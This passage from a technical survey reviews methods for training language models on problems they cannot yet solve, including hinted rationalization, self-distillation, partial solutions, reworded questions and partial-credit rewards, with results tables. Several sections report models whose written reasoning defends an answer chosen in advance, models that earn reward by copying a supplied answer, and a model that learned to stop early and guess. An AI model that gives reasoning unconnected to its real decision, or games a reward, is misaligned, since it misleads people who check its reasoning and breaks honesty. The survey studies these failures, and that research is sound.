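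The reasoning model then trains on several samples from the hinted copy, weighted by π/q and by their rate of correct answers. Long texts can make these weights erratic, so Zhou and colleagues replace the ratio with its average per token (the geometric mean). They acknowledge that this adds bias, which can be large. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% less probable without the hint, the true ratio is about 0.00004, but the average per token is 0.99. Averaging therefore removes the preference for short texts and most of the down-weighting. The method still improved on strong baselines in mathematics, programming and science with Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models.

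Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning*, object to sampling reasoning only when the model has been shown the answer. Training can then keep q away from reasoning to which the model gives low probability, but it does not ensure that q covers everything the model is likely to write when it has only the question, so some of what the model does in use would go untrained. Their method, CoVRL, randomly picks one of two prompts for each training example, one with the reasoning before the answer and the other with the answer first. It optimizes an even, token-by-token mixture of the two distributions and corrects for having sampled from only one of them.

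Mixing also keeps the weights from becoming too small. For a token sampled with the answer in view, the correction starts at ½(1 + π/q), which never falls below one half. A token that would be almost impossible without the answer therefore keeps about half the weight of one that is equally likely either way, and a separate penalty has to discourage it further. CoVRL needs no checking program because its reward is the probability the model assigns to the reference answer after the reasoning. Wen and colleagues report a gain of 12.4% over the base model and 2.3% over the best earlier method without a checker.

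The same idea works on ordinary text. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025), a passage from a web page takes the place of the answer, and the model writes the background knowledge and reasoning that might lie behind it. A 1.1-billion-parameter model improved over at least three rounds of training on mathematical web text to which it had added its own thoughts. Sampling more thoughts per passage, up to at least four, also helped, which brings the selected thoughts closer to the posterior distribution of thoughts given the passage.

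### Justifying an answer and finding one

A person who knows the answer to a problem can often write a convincing explanation without being able to solve the next problem. The objection to rationalization is that it trains a model on such explanations.

In their CommonsenseQA results, Zelikman and colleagues found rationales that reached the correct answer without justifying it. In some, the model wrote that the answer must have the property named in the question and that the chosen option has it, but never explained why it does. In others, the model mentioned the topic without giving an argument.

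More capable models have related faults. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that reasoning written with an expert solution in the prompt often refers to that solution, even when the prompt forbids it. Such reasoning also contains fewer self-corrections, because a model given the solution has little need to check its steps. Training on this text could teach a model not to check. The paper proposes having the model write most of the reasoning from the question alone and defer only where necessary to a copy of itself that is given the solution.

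The objection is weaker for problems where a derivation can be judged on its own. A proof found by working backward from the result is still a proof, and a model that learns to write it from the question has learned something useful. The working is also the same text with or without the hint.

People who read a model's reasoning as evidence of how it decided need that reasoning to have produced the answer, as well as to be valid. In a rationalized example, the answer shaped the reasoning. A model can learn to reproduce such text by working through steps that lead to the answer, or by choosing an answer first and then defending it. Fine-tuning rewards both, and the resulting text can look identical. Someone checking a medical or legal recommendation for a bad assumption might then find a sound argument that played no part in the decision.

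It is not known how often rationalization causes this. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 people to rank rationales by how well they justified the answer, and the participants were 30% more likely to rank STaR's rationales above the untrained model's. But a persuasive defense written after the fact would also rank well by that standard. Phan and colleagues did not formally assess their rationales, and they warn that users may take the mere existence of a rationale as evidence of truth. Yu and colleagues tested whether the reasoning affects the answer, which would be a better way to study the problem. On some of their tasks, the reasoning lost influence over the answer even though training included no hints, so avoiding rationalization would not make the written reasoning reliable.

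### How much of the answer to reveal

If the harm comes from seeing the answer, hints that reveal less of it should work better. *Nudging the Boundaries of LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of hint in reinforcement learning.

NuRL prepares the hints in advance. The model sees the question and the answer and explains why the answer is correct. It then condenses the explanation into a short cue that names the knowledge needed but gives no steps and no result. During training with GRPO, the model first attempts each problem without help. If all eight attempts fail, NuRL collects eight new ones, seven with the cue appended to the problem and one without it. Including an attempt without the cue makes it less likely that all eight will be correct.

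The hints, from least to most revealing, were an abstract cue, the first quarter of a solution, a full explanation of why the answer is correct, and the answer itself. The more a hint revealed, the lower the model's accuracy was after training. When the prompt included the answer, the model often learned to earn the reward by repeating it, which was useless at test time.

That last failure does not directly apply to STaR, which deletes the hint before training, so the model has nothing to copy. The explanation is closer to STaR's method, since the researchers replaced failed attempts with explanations written with the answer in view. It did worse than the cue and the partial solution. Some of the explanations revealed that the answer had been given, for example with a remark that it was already known and that another approach was therefore needed.

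Hints also hurt when the model didn't need them. Llama-3.2-3B scored 56.9% on MATH 500, a subset of the MATH test problems, after ordinary GRPO. Chen and colleagues got 58.0% by waiting until the model stopped improving under GRPO, then adding hints only to problems where every attempt failed. When they added hints to all problems at that stage, the model scored 53.1%.

Self-generated cues raised the average score across six benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.8 points, depending on the model. With Qwen3-4B, the share of training problems with at least one correct attempt stayed near 66% under plain GRPO. With cues it rose from 66% to 70%, so some problems that had contributed nothing to training began to contribute. Llama's pass@1024 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 63.6% to 69.7%. Because the questions are multiple-choice, more varied guessing could explain part of the gain.

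### Training a model to give hints

Hints written before training can't be tailored to the mistakes a model makes later. HiLL, from *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026), trains a second model to write the hints. When all eight of the reasoning model's attempts at a problem fail, the second model is given the question, one failed attempt and the reference solution, and writes four candidate hints. The reasoning model then makes eight attempts with each valid hint.

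Unlike STaR, HiLL keeps the hint in the prompt during the update. The model trains on the distribution it sampled from, so no importance weight is needed, but nothing guarantees that what it learns with the hint helps without it. Xia and colleagues therefore measure hint reliance,

ρ = log π(z | x, hint) − log π(z | x),

averaged over the correct hinted attempts. This is the negative logarithm of the importance weight from the pencil example. They prove that

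p ≥ p_h e^(−ρ),

where p_h is the pass rate with the hint and p the pass rate without it. If a hint raises the pass rate to 0.5 with a reliance of 2, the model already solves the problem unaided at least 7% of the time.

The inequality compares the same model with and without the hint, before the update, so it doesn't prove that training with a low-reliance hint will raise p. It also implies that for a never-solved problem with a p of one in a million, any hint that raises the pass rate to 0.5 has a reliance of at least 13. A strict penalty on reliance would rule out the hints such a problem needs. HiLL softens the penalty by dividing reliance by the length of the attempt. For a 1,000-token attempt, a reliance of 13 then reduces the hinter's reward by only about 4%.

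The rest of the reward is highest when about half the hinted attempts succeed. Hints that leak the answer are penalized. The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without hints | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| SAGE, an earlier method with self-generated hints | 23.9 | 42.3 |
| HiLL without the reliance penalty | 23.7 | 42.7 |
| HiLL | 24.6 | 44.2 |

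The last two rows differ only in the hinter's reward, so they give the cleanest comparison. The penalty added 0.9 and 1.5 points and made the hints shorter and less mathematical. For a problem about the path traced by the intersection of two moving lines, the hinter trained with the penalty wrote an 18-word hint to introduce a parameter and then eliminate it. The hinter trained without it wrote 108 words that defined the coordinates and set up the equations. Both versions scored higher than GRPO, but each step took 2.6 to 3.8 times as long.

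Some hints are less abstract than their length implies. One published example is about the shorter diagonal of a trapezoid, which is exactly 25, and the hint mentions a result just above 25. The hint is slightly wrong but still gives away most of the answer, although the rules forbid leaks.

### A copy of the model that sees the solution

On-policy self-distillation uses one model as both student and teacher. It is a form of on-policy distillation, the method used for DeepSeek-V4. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the student sees only the problem, while the teacher, a frozen copy of the initial model, also sees a reference solution. The student writes an attempt, and the teacher computes next-token probabilities at each point in it without generating any text. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

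This avoids two weaknesses of rationalization. The student trains on text it wrote without seeing the answer. Failed attempts provide a training signal at every token, so the student also learns from problems it has never solved.

Zhao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems and averaged their scores on three competitions. The best checkpoint of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 64.8%, compared with 61.8% before training and 64.0% for the best GRPO checkpoint. The 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 37.1% to 43.4%, while GRPO reached 37.7%. In their method, the student wrote one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens.

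Researchers have since asked how much of the solution the teacher should see. *Adaptive Teacher Exposure for Self-Distillation in LLM Reasoning* (2026) criticizes always showing the full solution as a default that nobody has justified. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) varies the level of detail, from a full solution to a strategy, a general direction, or just the problem's category. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and Swapnil (2026) also train the student to attend to the same parts of the text as the teacher, excluding the solution, which only the teacher sees. They gained 5.0 to 8.4 points over ordinary self-distillation, but part of that gain comes from avoiding the accuracy loss that the ordinary method caused in their runs, where it also lengthened responses.

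A simple control raises doubts about whether the solution matters at all. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment without the solution, and again with the solution to a different problem. Qwen3 models can answer directly (direct mode) or first write long, self-checking reasoning (thinking mode). In the original method, the student writes in direct mode while the teacher is in thinking mode. The results for Qwen3-8B are averages over the same three competitions.

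| What the teacher saw | Score in thinking mode | Score in direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| The problem's own solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| No solution | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Another problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |

The correct solution gave no advantage. When Adhinarta and colleagues turned off the teacher's thinking mode, the scores in direct mode fell back to between 19 and 21. The student had mainly learned to write in thinking mode when asked for a direct answer. Some of its responses contained the marker that closes a block of thinking, although no block was open.

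They also examined SDPO, a related method for programming tasks in which the teacher sees one of the student's successful attempts and the error messages from its tests. Earlier work had tested SDPO on problems that were also in the training set. On new problems, 200 steps of SDPO lowered the scores of three models by 0.5 to 9.9 points, while GRPO raised them by 2.6 to 4.9. On the training problems, SDPO had raised scores by about 20 points, and its solutions had become less varied.

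Finally, Adhinarta and colleagues compared the direction of each method's first update with the direction that would raise accuracy on new problems. On Qwen3-8B, the cosine similarity was 0.12 for GRPO on mathematics and about −0.16 for self-distillation, whichever solution the teacher saw. A negative value means a very small step would lower that accuracy. But the measure describes only the first step. Self-distillation with a thinking teacher had a negative value, yet it more than doubled the direct-mode score when the teacher saw no solution.

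## Partial solutions, reworded problems and partial credit

A model that never solves a whole problem may still finish a solution that someone else has started, pick the correct answer from a list, or get the first few steps right. Developers can train on any of these successes, even when the ordinary filter discards every attempt at the whole problem. Some of the resulting methods fit easily into rejection-sampling self-training, but others rely on graded rewards, which a keep-or-discard filter cannot use.

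### Four kinds of help in the self-training loop

Ding and colleagues added guidance to ordinary self-training. In each round, the model first makes eight attempts at every problem without help. When it solves a problem less than half the time, it makes up to eight more attempts with one of four kinds of help:

- The prompt contains the correct answer, as in STaR.
- The prompt contains the full reference rationale.
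- After a wrong attempt, a stronger model, Llama3-70B-Instruct, compares it with the reference rationale and writes feedback. The weaker model then tries again with its failed attempt and the feedback in the prompt.
- The prompt contains the first steps of the reference rationale, and more of them as failures accumulate.

The table gives costs and results for Llama3-8B. The scores are averages over the three datasets used in training and over three others.

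| Method | Attempts, all rounds | Training problems solved | Score, training datasets | Score, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-training | 240,000 | 68.6% | 36.9 | 39.1 |
| Up to 64 extra attempts, no help | 850,000 | 86.4% | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Up to 128 extra attempts, no help | 1,260,000 | 88.7% | 37.6 | 39.3 |
| Answer | 310,000 | 98.5% | 38.7 | 40.2 |
| Full rationale | 290,000 | 99.8% | 39.1 | 41.1 |
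| Feedback | 310,000 | 97.3% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| Gradual rationale | 320,000 | 90.2% | 41.6 | 41.3 |

Revealing the rationale gradually gave the best score on the training datasets for three of the four models. Compared with ordinary self-training, it raised the average there by 2.8 to 6.0 points, and on the other datasets by 2.2 to 3.3 points. The larger of these gains are hard to put down to noise. With Llama3-8B, the method took a third more attempts than ordinary self-training, whereas extra attempts without help took 3.5 to 5 times as many. (The counts leave out the stronger model's work in writing feedback.)

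The gradual method solved the fewest training problems of the four, so its advantage cannot come from covering more problems. When shown the full rationale, the model solved nearly everything but tended to skip steps. A partial rationale leaves the remaining steps for the model to work out, and the model sees more of the rationale only when it fails. Answers alone helped a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, very little, raising its score on the training datasets from 12.6 to 13.2, while gradual rationales raised it to 16.0.

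The first kind of help requires only an answer key. The other three require a worked solution to every hard problem, and feedback also requires the stronger model.

### Choosing the shortest prefix that works

Qu and colleagues use partial solutions in on-policy reinforcement learning on much harder problems. They selected 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. For each problem, their method, POPE, takes a solution by a human or another outside source, cuts it off at several evenly spaced points, and has the model continue from each. It keeps the shortest prefix that leads to at least one success. If none does, it uses a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution.

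The model then trains with GRPO on equal numbers of guided and unguided versions of the problems. In the guided version, the prompt contains the prefix and an instruction to study it and complete the solution. The loss covers only the tokens the model writes, so the model does not learn to imitate the prefix.

The table includes two fine-tuning baselines and two competitions that were not in the training data, AIME and HMMT, the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament.

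| Training | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, no prefixes | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| Fine-tuning on full reference solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes plus the model's own correct continuations | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

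The untrained model's scores are above zero because it solved some of these problems when Qu and colleagues tested it again.

POPE improved pass@16 on the hard problems far more than pass@1, so it mostly helped the model occasionally solve problems it couldn't solve before. However, the model trained on these problems and could have partly memorized them. The gain of almost seven points on HMMT over reinforcement learning without prefixes is better evidence that the model learned something general.

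The method in the last row is the closest to rejection-sampling self-training. The model did worse on the hard problems than it did with unaided reinforcement learning, and it scored ten points lower on AIME than it had before training. Reinforcement learning that started from this fine-tuned model also worked poorly, because the model's attempts had become too uniform to produce new solutions.

This baseline differs from POPE in more than the training method, though. Its training text begins with the human prefix, so the model learns to imitate that prefix. The training set also covers at most 256 problems, and fine-tuning ran for three epochs. Developers could exclude the prefix from the loss and add ordinary correct attempts at other problems, but Qu and colleagues did not test this.

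### Why guided practice carries over

Qu and colleagues explain why learning to finish a partial solution could help a model solve the problem from scratch. A reasoning model often goes back over the partial solution it is given, checks it and restates it in its own words. It therefore learns to succeed from points close to the start of the problem, including some that it could plausibly reach without help. When it gets no partial solution, it only has to reach one of those points.

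To test this, they changed the instruction to forbid the model from repeating, paraphrasing or mentioning any part of the guidance. The model then solved more of the guided problems but had a lower pass@32 on the unguided ones.

In one published example, the task is to find the largest possible value of a sum over numbers arranged in a circle. The guidance is to try making each number much smaller than the one before. After training with the usual instruction, the model considered making the later numbers very small even without the guidance. After training with the restriction, it set all the numbers equal and found only loose bounds.

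Part of this result may have a simpler explanation. When the model restates the guidance, the restated steps become part of its own attempt, so training on a successful attempt makes those steps more likely too. With the restriction, the attempt leaves those steps out, so training improves only the ending. If either explanation is right, guided attempts should make better training data when they contain the whole argument.

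### Guided solutions in the model's own words

In *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) collect attempts of this kind and fine-tune on them before reinforcement learning. They give the model the first 80% of the sentences in a human solution and instruct it to derive its own. The withheld part usually contains the answer. A program keeps the correct attempts, adds correct attempts made without the partial solution, and restricts the training set to problems the model originally solved less than a quarter of the time. This amounts to one round of rejection-sampling self-training with guidance.

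The hint helped less than one might expect. Wu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B-Instruct attempt each of 4,428 olympiad-level problems in OmniMath 64 times with the hint and 64 times without it.

| Outcome | Share of problems |
|---|---|
| Solved both with and without the hint | 65.0% |
| Solved only with the hint | 5.9% |
| Solved only without the hint | 3.6% |
| Solved neither way | 25.6% |

The model would probably have solved some of the 5.9% with another 64 attempts and no hint. The net advantage of the hint was 2.2 points. A quarter of the problems remained unsolved even with most of the solution in the prompt. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the model's difficulty in following advanced human arguments and to the checker, which cannot reliably judge proofs and other open-ended answers.

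They then trained three versions of the model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. These are average scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and BeyondAIME, a harder set of 100 problems.

| Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning | 16 attempts per problem | 64 attempts per problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.2 | 55.8 |
| The model's own correct attempts, no hints | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| The same plus guided attempts | 53.7 | 57.3 |

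Guided attempts added 0.7 and 1.5 points over ordinary self-training. Without any fine-tuning, increasing the number of attempts from 16 to 64 added 4.6 points. Fine-tuning directly on the human solutions did substantially worse than fine-tuning on guided attempts.

Wu and colleagues started from the same model as Qu and colleagues, so their results are roughly comparable. Before any reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on guided attempts raised the AIME 2025 score from 46.7 to 47.8, while the baseline that included human prefixes lost ten points. Imitating human text may therefore have caused much of the drop in that baseline, but the evidence is weak because the two training sets also differ in size and content. Both methods need a reference solution, but a self-training loop can use Wu and colleagues' version unchanged.

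### Changing the form of the question

Developers without reference solutions can make the question easier instead. *Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) turns an open question into a multiple-choice question with four or ten options, or into a cloze question, which shows part of the answer. If the answer is 101, the cloze version might show a 1 and two blanks. Qwen3-4B-Instruct writes the new versions, and scripts check them, for example by confirming that exactly one option is correct. The model answering the question still has to state the full answer, not just an option's letter.

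Chen and colleagues began with 37,500 of the hardest problems in a mathematics collection called BigMath. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 64 attempts at 8,922 of them. GPT-5.4 classified a third of these as incomplete or unanswerable. Chen and colleagues kept only the 958 problems for which the most common of three GPT-5.4 answers matched the answer key. That filter also removes sound problems that are too hard for GPT-5.4, so it does not show that the rest are faulty. Still, a large share of never-solved mathematics problems can evidently be defective, as in the software tasks that Zhang and colleagues audited. With the full method, Llama-3.2-3B scored 24.2% on MATH 500 after training on all 8,922 problems and 32.2% after training on the 958. Qwen's score barely changed.

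With four options, the model answered 33.8% of the hard problems correctly, but random guessing would give 25%. If it solves a fraction s of them and guesses on the rest, then s + (1 − s)/4 = 0.338, so s is about 0.12. Roughly two thirds of the correct attempts would then be lucky guesses.

Chen and colleagues nevertheless fine-tuned on the correct attempts and tested the model on the original open questions, where it had scored zero.

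| Form of the training questions | Score on the original open questions |
|---|---|
| Four options | 11.1% |
| Ten options | 15.5% |
| Cloze | 18.9% |

The order is consistent with lucky attempts doing harm, because fewer guesses succeed with ten options than with four. But the model had trained on the answers to these same problems, so it may have remembered some. On the benchmark of problems unsolved in 64 attempts, cloze training reached only 4.3% with Qwen and 2.5% with Llama. It also lowered the average on five other benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.0 points respectively.

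Training on both four-option and cloze questions worked better than training on either format alone. Qwen's score on MATH 500 rose from 78.8% to about 80% with either format and to 82.6% with both. On a hard subset of OmniMath, its score rose from 15.7% to 18.4% with both formats, but by no more than half a point with either one. These runs used rejection sampling and fine-tuning, so they show that self-training can benefit from reworded problems.

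The full Cog-DRIFT method uses GRPO. Every problem starts as a multiple-choice question with four options. When at least half the attempts succeed, the problem moves to ten options, then to the cloze version, and finally to the open question. On problems unsolved in 64 attempts, Qwen reached 10.1% and Llama 8.6%, compared with 6.4% and zero when GRPO trained them on the open questions. Each model's average on the other five benchmarks rose by about four points. Qwen's largest gain was 12.4 points on GPQA, but its AIME 2025 score fell by 1.4 points.

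Rewording requires only the answer key, although Chen and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to clean the data. It suits problems with short answers that can be listed among plausible wrong options or, if they are numbers, partly hidden. Their fine-tuning examples keep the reworded question. Storing the same attempts with the original question would be rationalization with a vaguer hint.

### Keeping the sound steps of a failed attempt

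An agent may work through dozens of sensible steps on a software task and fail because of one bad edit. Slinko and colleagues examined 20 attempts by hand and found that mistakes made up at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones. Their method, step rejection fine-tuning, trains on the steps that were not mistakes.

A critic, Claude 4 Sonnet, labels every step in a failed attempt as good, unnecessary or harmful. Fine-tuning then applies the ordinary next-token loss to every step except the harmful ones. The harmful steps stay in the context, so the model can learn to recover from a mistake without learning to make it. Labeling 5,000 failed attempts cost $660.

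Slinko and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on existing attempts by a stronger model and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software issues.

| Training data | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| None | 7.0% |
| 5,000 successful attempts | 30.9% |
| 5,000 failed attempts, all steps | 28.5% |
| Both, all steps | 28.5% |
| Both, without the harmful steps of failed attempts | 32.2% |
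| Both, without the harmful steps of any attempt | 29.4% |

Step rejection gained 1.3 points over ordinary rejection sampling, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.3. It did not widen the range of issues the model could solve, since pass@7 was 45.8% with either method. The critic was also rather weak. On 444 hand-labeled steps, it found only 28% of the harmful ones, and 60% of the steps it flagged were harmful. This may be why removing flagged steps from successful attempts made the result worse.

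Most surprisingly, training only on failed attempts, with their mistakes left in, brought the model most of the way from 7.0% to 30.9% (third row of the table). Much of what the student learned was apparently how the stronger model approaches problems, whether or not it solves them.

Self-training could not benefit in this way. The score function averages to zero, so an initial training step on all of a model's own attempts has no expected effect. Any improvement would have to come from the critic's choice of steps, and this critic misses most of the harmful ones. Developers can add the method to a self-training loop because it needs no reference solution and uses an ordinary fine-tuning loss. But the 1.3-point gain comes from distillation, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work in self-training.

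### Counting the points an attempt reaches

A step can be sound without bringing the model closer to the answer. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) instead measures progress by breaking a reference solution into points, such as intermediate results, and counting how many an attempt reaches.

Let φ be the number of reference points reached so far. Each segment of the attempt earns the increase in φ that it causes:

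reward for a segment = φ after the segment − φ before it.

These rewards add up to the number of points the attempt reaches. If a solution has ten points and a four-segment attempt reaches two in its first segment, two more in its second and then goes wrong, the segments earn 2, 2, 0 and 0. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give the whole attempt zero.

On its own, this rule would penalize shortcuts, because an attempt that reached nine points and then failed would earn more than one that passed through only five and found the answer. Fu and colleagues therefore give any attempt that reaches the final answer full credit for every point, which is more than a failed attempt can earn. If some policy can always reach the answer, the best policies are then the same as with a reward for the final answer alone.

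The benefit should grow with the length of the problem. Suppose a problem takes 20 sequential steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. Only 1.2% of its attempts succeed, and 16 attempts would all fail about 83% of the time. But an average attempt gets about four steps in, and nearly every group contains differences in progress that the model can learn from.

Fu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-1.7B on GSM-Infinite, which generates word problems of any chosen length. They used a Gemini model to judge which points each attempt had reached. The table gives success rates after equal amounts of training.

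| Reward | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Correct final answer | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9% | 7.5% | 8.0% |
| Points reached by the whole attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Points reached in each segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

Crediting segments was the only reward that brought substantial progress on long problems, but on short ones it had no advantage over checking the final answer. Rewarding consistency did not help on long problems, which supports the view that a model can reason correctly without getting closer to a solution.

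The method's gains were smaller on real mathematics. On Polaris problems, it reached 25.8% training accuracy, compared with 20.3% for GRPO. On test problems from the same source, it scored 45.9% and GRPO scored 44.1%. It was 2.5 points ahead of GRPO on HMMT but 2.5 points behind on AIME.

The hardest test used a subset of the POPE problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed 16 times with 8,000 tokens per attempt. Progressive point matching did better than POPE, which had been the best of the other methods. With a training limit of 4,000 tokens, the model's initial success rate was zero, so the training signal had to come from partial credit. The model still improved when later given 16,000 tokens, and it did better than a model trained with 8,000. At the 8,000-token limit, a correct answer was just possible, and the model learned to stop early and guess.

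The method needs a reference solution for each problem and a judge model. Fu and colleagues used it only in reinforcement learning, and a keep-or-discard filter cannot use graded scores directly. Developers could keep the segments that reach a new point and leave the others out of the loss, as Slinko and colleagues do with harmful steps, but none of the experiments discussed here tested that combination.

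### Scoring progress without a reference solution

Agnihotri and Kapoor give partial credit without a reference solution. Their critic, a 26-billion-parameter model, reads an attempt with n steps and assigns a probability q to each possible location of the first error, including none. The progress score is the expected share of steps before that error:

progress = q(none) + Σ q(step k) × (k − 1)/n, summed over the steps.

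For a five-step attempt, the critic might assign a probability of 0.7 to an error in step 4, 0.2 to an error in step 2 and 0.1 to no error. Progress is then (0.7 × 3/5) + (0.2 × 1/5) + (0.1 × 1) = 0.56.

Three GRPO runs each trained Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps on the 1,758 MATH problems that it had solved in at most three of eight attempts. The first run based its reward on the answer key alone. The second replaced the key with the critic, and its reward was the critic's estimate of the probability that the answer was correct, plus as much as half of the remaining credit, depending on progress. The third gave full credit to answers that matched the key and half the progress score to failed attempts, so the five-step example would earn 0.28.

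| Reward | MATH 500 | Hardest level of MATH 500 |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2 | 44.8 |
| Critic alone | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| Answer key | 75.3 | 50.6 |
| Answer key plus progress | 75.7 | 52.1 |

The critic alone was weaker than the answer key here, although the critic's estimate of correctness had matched the key when training covered all 5,584 problems. On the hard problems it was overconfident, giving attempts an average probability of 0.28 of being correct when only 17% were. Correct attempts therefore earned 0.73 on average and wrong ones 0.41, a much smaller difference than the answer key's 1 and 0. Agnihotri and Kapoor had calibrated the critic on 1,024 labeled answers of mixed difficulty, and they suggest recalibrating it on about a hundred hard ones.

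None of the differences between the three rewards is statistically significant, and each run used a single random seed. When progress was added to the key, 42% to 51% of training groups had no correct attempt, so the model would have learned nothing from them with the key alone, but the gain over the key alone was 0.4 points. With the critic alone, pass@4 did not improve, so the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but did not solve a wider range of problems.

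A rejection filter cannot use the progress score, but it could use the error's location. Agnihotri and Kapoor took 800 failed attempts and had the model restart each one just before the step the critic had flagged. The model reached the correct answer 13.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% when it restarted just after that step and 9.1% when it restarted before a random step. The critic's advantage over random choice is therefore modest. Successful restarts produce complete attempts in the model's own words, which a filter could keep like any others, but any error the critic had missed before the flagged step would enter the training data too.

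## Training on easier problems first

Training on easier problems that require the same skills may raise the pass rate on a never-solved problem enough that an occasional attempt succeeds. Developers don't need a hint or reference solution for the hard problem, but they do need suitable easier problems.

### Two cases from 2022

Zelikman and colleagues found that, without rationalization, GPT-J learned STaR's addition task one length at a time, adding longer numbers correctly only after it had learned the next shorter length. They generated 50,000 sums of two whole numbers with one to five digits each and sampled 10,000 of them in every round. GPT-J worked through each sum from right to left, writing one line for each pair of digits and noting the carry.

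A longer sum repeats the same step as a shorter one. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others. It then solves a five-digit sum with probability q^5, which is about 3% at q = 0.5 and 77% at q = 0.95. Training on short sums can produce that increase in q. In a run with rationalization, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums around the 20th round, and the model later solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, which it had never seen in training.

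Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, controlled the difficulty more precisely. Their 774-million-parameter model wrote proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, so an attempt with faulty reasoning cannot pass. They used expert iteration, which is rejection-sampling self-training with a search added. The model suggested proof steps, a search program tried to assemble them into a proof, and steps from successful searches became training data. Each round started from the same base model and fine-tuned it on proofs from all rounds so far.

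The researchers generated 5,600 inequalities by combining well-known ones to a depth of 0 to 6, with 800 at each depth. They supplied no proofs for these, but the model had trained on proofs of 100 other inequalities at depth 1. Expert iteration eventually proved 6 of the 800 inequalities at depth 6 (under 1%), even though nobody had given the model a proof that difficult. A control that kept searching without retraining proved none at that depth.

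Polu and colleagues then targeted miniF2F, a benchmark of formalized competition problems. They translated 327 textbook and competition exercises into Lean by hand and added them, along with the inequalities, to about 25,000 theorems from Lean's mathematical library. With 64 searches per problem, the model proved 33.6% of the miniF2F test set before expert iteration, 35.2% after expert iteration on the library theorems alone, and 36.6% after expert iteration on all three sources. The model proved only 100 of the 327 exercises, which the researchers took as a sign that the set had too few problems of intermediate difficulty.

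### How success spreads between problems

Let p be the pass rate of the hard problem, g the direction in which training on easier problems moves the parameters, and η the size of a small step. The step changes log p by approximately

η × (g · ∇log p),

where the dot is the inner product. It is positive when the two directions roughly agree, near zero when they are unrelated and negative when they conflict. The easier problems help only in the first case.

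The step changes log p, so it multiplies the pass rate p by some factor. If p starts at one in a million and every step adds 0.01 to log p, then after 700 steps the pass rate has grown about 1,100-fold, to roughly 0.001. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 such problems, a round would produce 0.016 correct attempts on average before this training and about 18 after it. Real updates are unlikely to stay aligned for so long, but the example shows how a problem can look impossible for many rounds while its pass rate is rising.

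### Easier graphs that helped and easier graphs that didn't

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied a task that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved during training. The prompt lists the connections in a star-shaped graph, and the model has to find the path from the center to a named endpoint. The hard graphs have ten branches of ten nodes each.

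Ordinary reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, scored zero, as did three methods designed to get more out of rare successes. VinePPO credits each reasoning step with the change in how often continuations succeed. Progress rewards work similarly, but another model, the prover, writes the continuations. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning rewards getting at least one correct answer among several. All four methods worked on small graphs that the model initially solved about 20% of the time, so faulty code is unlikely to explain the zero scores. VinePPO and progress rewards failed because no continuation succeeded, which left every step with the same credit.

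Prakash and Buvanesh then went back to Dr. GRPO and changed only the training data, mixing easier graphs with the hard ones in equal proportions.

| Easier graphs added | Hard graphs solved after training? | Behavior on the hard graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Five branches of five nodes | Yes | Searched the branches successfully |
| Two branches of five nodes | No | Often explored two branches, then answered |
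| Five branches of two nodes | No | Did not backtrack |
| All three kinds | Yes | Searched the branches successfully |

In both failed mixtures, the average reward leveled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half of the data and none of the hard half. It had learned methods that worked on the easy graphs. The model has no reason to check a third branch when a graph has only two, and it can read a two-node path directly from the list.

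A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard graphs. A self-training loop that started from this model and sampled the hard graphs would have plenty of correct attempts to keep. A model trained on an equal mixture of the two kinds of graph solved about 85% of the hard ones.

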